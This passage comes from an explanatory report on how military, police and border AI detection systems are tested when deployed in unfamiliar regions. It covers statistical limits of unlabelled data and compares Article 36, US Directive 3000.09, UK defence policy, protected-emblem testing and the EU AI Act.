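Another substitute is to imitate the foreign region with domestic data. Sarkar, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable Geospatial AI for Satellite Ground Station Siting Using LiDAR-Derived Terrain Intelligence* for a model that estimates the height of trees and buildings that could block radio signals. The model learned from more than 50,000 plots in the United States where aircraft had measured heights with lasers. Comparable measurements were not available abroad, so the researchers sampled the mixture of land cover in each foreign country and selected American plots with the same mixture.

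The model explained 58% to 78% of the variation in height on these matched sets, compared with 76.5% in the ordinary American test. The researchers call this strong preliminary evidence that the model has learned relationships that transfer, but "not a substitute for true overseas labeled evaluation".

That caveat deserves more weight than the encouraging figures, because every plot in the test was American. For a detector, the same approach amounts to

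estimated accuracy abroad = sum over land types of (share of land type abroad × accuracy on that land type at home)

If a detector is right 90% of the time on American farmland and 60% in American desert, its estimated accuracy in a country with 20% farmland and 80% desert is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. This accounts for the amount of desert, but it works only if the country's desert is as difficult as American desert. It misses errors caused by foreign roofs, vehicles or customs. Estimating vegetation and building height is also a different task from recognising objects, so the results are only weak evidence about detectors.

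### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

All these tools assume that something stays the same between regions. Garg and colleagues proved that, even with perfect knowledge of the training region and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one, no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there unless a further assumption fixes the correct labels.

No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect when inputs that look the same need different labels. In the example of the two villages, footage of a wedding is identical to footage of men preparing an attack. The system's confidence, the dissimilarity index, the transport distance, the agreement between networks and the prediction sets are all calculated from the footage, so they would be the same for both villages.

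Uncertainty about the type of shift can cause the same problem even when local meanings have not changed. Suppose that half the scenes in the training region contain a truck, and that a detector raises an alarm for 90% of scenes with a truck and 10% of those without. In that region, 90% of its alarms are correct. In a new region, it raises an alarm in 18% of scenes, a rate that fits covariate shift and label shift equally well. Under covariate shift, the share of alarms that are correct stays at 90%. Under label shift, the detector's two error rates stay the same, so only 10% of scenes contain a truck and only half the alarms are correct.

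In 2026, Han and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction sets. Without local labels or a further assumption, a rule that is safe in every possible version of the new region must return needlessly large sets in some versions, even with more unlabelled images.

Regions with different customs often look different too, so a detector that flags unfamiliar clothing or buildings may also warn users about a place where conduct has other meanings. This makes such detectors more useful in practice than the theory alone would suggest. But they don't measure customs, so users can't infer anything about local customs from the absence of a warning.

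### Grounds for refusing or approving deployment

Any of these tools can justify refusing or postponing deployment. If a detector scores only 60% on American desert, an army has good reason not to rely on it in a foreign desert. The same is true if its prediction sets include almost every label, because the system then cannot tell the labels apart. A high dissimilarity index, a large transport distance or many out-of-distribution flags are weaker evidence of failure, because a system can work well in a region missing from its training data. They still show that existing test results may not apply to the new region, which is enough reason to require local labels before anyone acts on the system's output.

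No single tool can justify approval for a security task. High confidence is the least useful of them, as the Air Force test shows. Where a label's meaning is very unlikely to change, as with "ship", good results from several tools and from held-out regions could support limited use, such as sorting images for analysts who will check every one anyway. Such results could not support using labels such as "hostile" or "suspicious".

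Approval for anything more requires a random sample of local images, labelled by people who know the place. Han and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of labelled examples their method needs to set a useful threshold for each class. For ten classes, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, it gives 57 examples per class, or 570 in all. Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many labels. Finding enough examples of rare classes also takes much longer.

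The label-free tools can help in deciding where to spend that effort. Meyer and Pebesma suggest collecting new training data where the dissimilarity index is high. That is sensible for improving a model, but a test sample should also include plenty of scenes that look familiar, because the model may misread some of those too, for example by mistaking a wedding for an attack.

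## Testing rules for military, police and border systems

Few laws or policies require perception systems to be tested on a random sample of local images, labelled by people who know the place. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The British Ministry of Defence has a general AI policy, and the European Union's AI Act covers police and border systems.

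| Rule | Is evidence from the intended region required? | Who produces it? | What happens after a move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not expressly | The state acquiring the weapon | No express duty to repeat the review |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, but no set method or score | Mainly the military service that owns the weapon | New senior review if the environment differs substantially |
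| UK defence AI policy | Not expressly | The ministry's own teams | Further testing in new contexts |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the choice of data | The supplier | New assessment if the change counts as substantial |

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". If the weapon relies on a detector to choose targets, the detector's errors affect that determination. A weapon that mistakes minibuses for military trucks might be lawful to use over an empty desert but unlawful to use over a town.

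The article sets no test method, minimum accuracy or testing location. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. A strict reviewer could demand evidence from every kind of region where the state expects to fight, while a lenient one could assume that the weapon recognises targets as designed and consider only whether attacking those targets would be lawful. This choice matters little for a rifle, which works much the same way everywhere, but it can determine whether anyone checks a perception system's regional accuracy.

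In its 2025 legal analysis, SIPRI recommends using weapons reviews to check that a system's data represent the place where the state intends to use the system. Reviewers could also test whether results differ between groups of people and require training data from several settings. SIPRI leaves open whether international law already requires these measures or they are only good practice. States also have no agreed testing standard, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on them to develop common good practices for tests and legal reviews.

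### How recognition errors can break the laws of war

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, does not mention bias in AI, but SIPRI links two kinds of AI error to its existing principles. The principle of distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at military targets, and an army may breach it by attacking civilians whom a system has misidentified as fighters. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A system that fails to detect civilians can lead a commander to underestimate that harm.

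Suppose a system detects 80% of people in its training region but only 40% in a new region, with no false alarms in either. In the new region, it counts four civilians near a target. A commander who relies on the 80% figure will estimate that five civilians are present (4 / 0.8), when the better estimate is ten (4 / 0.4).

According to SIPRI, a system trained without images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them. Another system that uses phone activity to locate civilians might overlook communities with few phones. War can also make good data out of date. Research cited by SIPRI found that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict.

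A third principle, precaution, requires armies to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI argues that this duty extends to the design of a system, including the choice of training data. If soldiers act on a wrong recommendation without considering bias or checking further, SIPRI treats that as a breach of the duty to take precautions rather than of distinction. Negligence may be enough for a breach, without proof that the soldiers intended harm. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) particularly emphasizes this principle.

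Whether an error amounts to a violation depends largely on whether the army could or should have foreseen it. If a regional test has shown the army that its detector fails in a desert left out of the training data, it could hardly call a similar failure in another desert unforeseeable. Skipping the test might not protect the army either, since regional failures are well documented and not looking for them could itself be negligent.

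SIPRI recommends that states recruit specialists, routinely map the sources of bias when they procure a system, and train their buyers to recognise bias. Operators should also know what the training data contained, how it was labelled and how the system performed in tests. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states take that position.

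Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. These limits would prevent many errors in interpreting people's behavior, because a depot's status does not depend on what people nearby are doing. Systems could still misidentify buildings in unfamiliar regions, since building shapes and materials also vary by region.

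### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires the military services to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show that they work in "realistic operational environments". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

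Testers would almost certainly have to use conditions like those in the intended region to meet the standard of realism. But the directive sets no minimum accuracy or number of test scenes, and it does not require testing in places absent from the training data. A service could therefore report a good result from tests at the same range where the training images were taken.

The directive is clearer about modified weapons, which need a new senior review if, for example, their "intended operational environments" "substantially differ" from those already approved. It does not define a substantial difference. Two dry regions may look alike to an official but differ in ways that confuse a detector, as the Maven team found when it encountered more scrub and fewer buildings in the Middle East.

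The review rule also refers to modified versions and variants of a weapon, so it may not apply when an army ships an unchanged weapon to another continent. But commanders have a separate duty to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval, so they have good reason to find out where the tests took place.

Before the weapon is fielded, the officials must confirm that a system is in place to detect changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use", and that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Maven's six updates in about eight days show how useful fast reprogramming can be. Developers still need correct local labels to know what to fix and whether an update worked.

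In a letter to the Pentagon objecting to plans for a rapid update, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote that the directive ensures weapons are "geographically delimited in use" (Gallego, 2026). The rule behind this phrase requires a weapon to complete its attacks within an area consistent with the commander's intentions. It does not require any training or test data from that area, so a weapon could comply and still misidentify objects there.

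The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a detector on a surveillance drone. It probably also excludes platforms like Maven, which recommend targets but do not fire weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons still need realistic tests but are exempt from the senior review. The strictest checks may therefore not apply to software that misidentifies a target for a human operator, even if the operator approves the target within seconds.

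The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. An emergency in an unfamiliar country is a likely reason to request a waiver, so waivers may be most tempting when regional evidence is weakest. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists an enacted provision on notification of these waivers. Notification makes waivers easier to scrutinise but does not provide the missing regional evidence.

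### Changes to US testing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests and evaluates the results for weapons under its oversight. It also helps decide when a change of environment calls for more testing. The order did not remove these duties.

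On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for annual reviews of the policy, though not of each weapon. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which the government will publish only "where appropriate".

The memorandum could strengthen or weaken regional testing. It calls for robust AI, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testing for robustness in this sense would include unfamiliar regions. But the memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official under time pressure could treat months of local data collection as such a barrier. The planned AI test range, if Congress funds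 it, would help with regional failures only if testers used data from many landscapes, not just the range itself.

Gallego warned a week later that a rapid update could leave less time for testing, and asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. NOTUS also reports a Pentagon official's view that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. Operators need to know where the software has been tested to exercise that responsibility properly.

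Five U.S. senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, Just Security (2026) reports. A Senate panel had approved a set of rules by July, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

State laws on advanced AI may do little to fill the gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points to an Illinois bill that requires companies to evaluate catastrophic risks, and argues that such frameworks have historically left out military targeting software. It adds that companies mostly test their models in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about use under time pressure. A regional test on still images would also fail to show whether hurried operators notice the system's mistakes.

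### British defence policy

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under Article 36. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also requires its teams to keep reviewing and testing the reliability of AI systems, particularly when they are "deployed in new contexts". In November 2024, the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that turns the policy's principles into internal requirements.

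The British wording addresses regional failures better than the American rule in one respect, because it calls for further testing when a system is used in a new context, even if nobody has modified the system. It also applies to AI in general, so it covers an unarmed drone's detector as well as a weapon. But the policy does not define a new context or set a minimum accuracy for one. The ministry both produces the evidence and decides whether it is good enough, and outsiders seldom see the results.

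### Tests for protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the laws of war protect. Military tests do not check whether targeting software recognises these emblems, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article argues that military training data consist largely of combat and lawful targets, and that the emblems appear to be missing or treated as background. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers.

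Aid convoys can easily look military because they often use armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and communicate regularly with armed groups. A detector could correctly identify an armoured vehicle but miss the emblem that marks it as part of a relief mission.

Unlike gestures or gatherings, the red cross, red crescent and red crystal have the same legal meaning everywhere, so testers do not need to know local customs to label them. Tests still need to cover all three emblems, because relief societies in many Muslim-majority countries use the red crescent, and a system tested only on red crosses might miss it. Smaller aid groups have their own logos, which developers are even less likely to have included in their tests.

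Just Security proposes a pass/fail test that software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders confirm before deployment that each system has been validated for local aid workers and civilian conditions. The second proposal would amount to a regional test with a named officer responsible for it.

The argument is stronger as a case for testing than as evidence of past failures. The article includes no test results, and the contents of military training sets are mostly secret. It suggests that algorithms may have contributed to strikes in Afghanistan and Lebanon on cars carrying water jugs, but acknowledges that it is impossible to know how those targets were selected. It also concludes that having no emblem requirement falls short of the duty to take precautions, whereas SIPRI wants states to clarify what that duty requires.

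An emblem test would need to include small, dirty and partly hidden markings, since testing on a few clear photographs would be little help in judging how well the software recognises emblems from a drone at high altitude. Fighters may misuse the emblems, although this is illegal, so when the software detects one it could withhold its recommendation and alert an analyst, who may have other information. It should never treat the absence of an emblem as evidence that someone is a fighter.

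### Police and border systems under the EU AI Act

Article 10(4) of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for regional evidence. It covers the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These data must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. A company selling a detector for a forested border in Finland could not easily justify using only footage of the Spanish coast.

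The word "behavioural" is especially useful because it extends the requirement beyond how a place looks to what people do there. For a system that assesses conduct at a border, suitable data might include footage of how local people queue, travel or greet relatives. However, Article 10(4) does not specify who should label this footage, so a company could collect the right scenes but have them labelled by outsiders who misinterpret them.

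The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Under Article 42, a provider is presumed to have complied with Article 10(4) if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting the intended setting. But a detector trained and tested on Romanian footage could still do badly in Romania. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but it gives no figure and does not require providers to report the region where the system performs worst.

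Whether a system needs a new assessment after it is moved to another country depends partly on how the provider has described its purpose. If the instructions cover one country's border, a police force in another country would be using the system outside its assessed purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but it is less clear whether moving unchanged software counts as such a modification. If the provider instead describes the purpose as border surveillance throughout the EU, a move within the EU stays within that purpose. The provider should then have data suited to all the borders where the system may operate, which makes a vague description harder to defend.

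The high-risk list includes remote face recognition and systems that detect or identify people for border control. It does not clearly include police software that detects abandoned bags or raised arms without identifying anyone, as in the Paris and London trials. Article 10(4) may therefore not apply to some of the behaviour recognition systems that depend most on local context.

The Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If border police and soldiers flew the same detector over the same valley, the Act would require regionally suitable data only for the police version. Armies are still bound by the laws of war, but those laws contain no equivalent data rule.

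These requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI in products such as machinery and lifts apply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Until December 2027, police forces that want regional evidence will have to require it in their contracts or rely on other laws.

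### Limiting approval to tested regions

Developers can reasonably object that they cannot foresee everywhere people will use their systems. SIPRI itself raises this problem, noting that many military systems build on foundation models that private companies trained for general use. Wars also start in unexpected places, and nobody can label a fair sample of images from territory that an enemy controls. A rule that required evidence from every possible region would keep useful systems out of service, including some that might help soldiers avoid harming civilians.

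An approval can be limited to the conditions in which testers found that the system worked. For example, it might allow an army to use a detector to find trucks in northern Kenya's drylands, by day, in the dry season, with a particular camera at altitudes of 1,000 to 2,000 metres. The army, which knows where it is going, would have to obtain new evidence before using the detector elsewhere, so the developer would not need to predict where the next war will be.

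The American directive already works partly this way, because each senior approval has a scope that can exclude a substantial change of environment. Regulators could define that scope more precisely by naming the tested terrain, seasons, sensors and types of target instead of countries.

For renewal, a detector that has passed in farmland, forest and desert needs new tests only in snow if an army is sending it to a snowy region. Until the army has the results, analysts could use the detector to sort images, provided they check its output and can also review images in which it found nothing. Their corrections would supply some of the missing labels.

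This system would work best for objects whose identity does not depend on local custom, such as ships and tanks. Labels like "hostile" are harder, because their meaning can change between neighbouring districts or as a war goes on. Approval for such labels would have to cover much smaller areas and expire sooner, and in many places it would be safer not to grant it.

A regional limit also has to be enforced, probably by someone other than the supplier. In January 2026, Hegseth called for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today. Under the White House's June memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no company can block or disable a system on which US forces depend. There are good military reasons for this, since a supplier could otherwise stop an operation. But a company that knows its detector is untested in snow may only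 be able to warn the Pentagon, which would have to impose the limit on itself.
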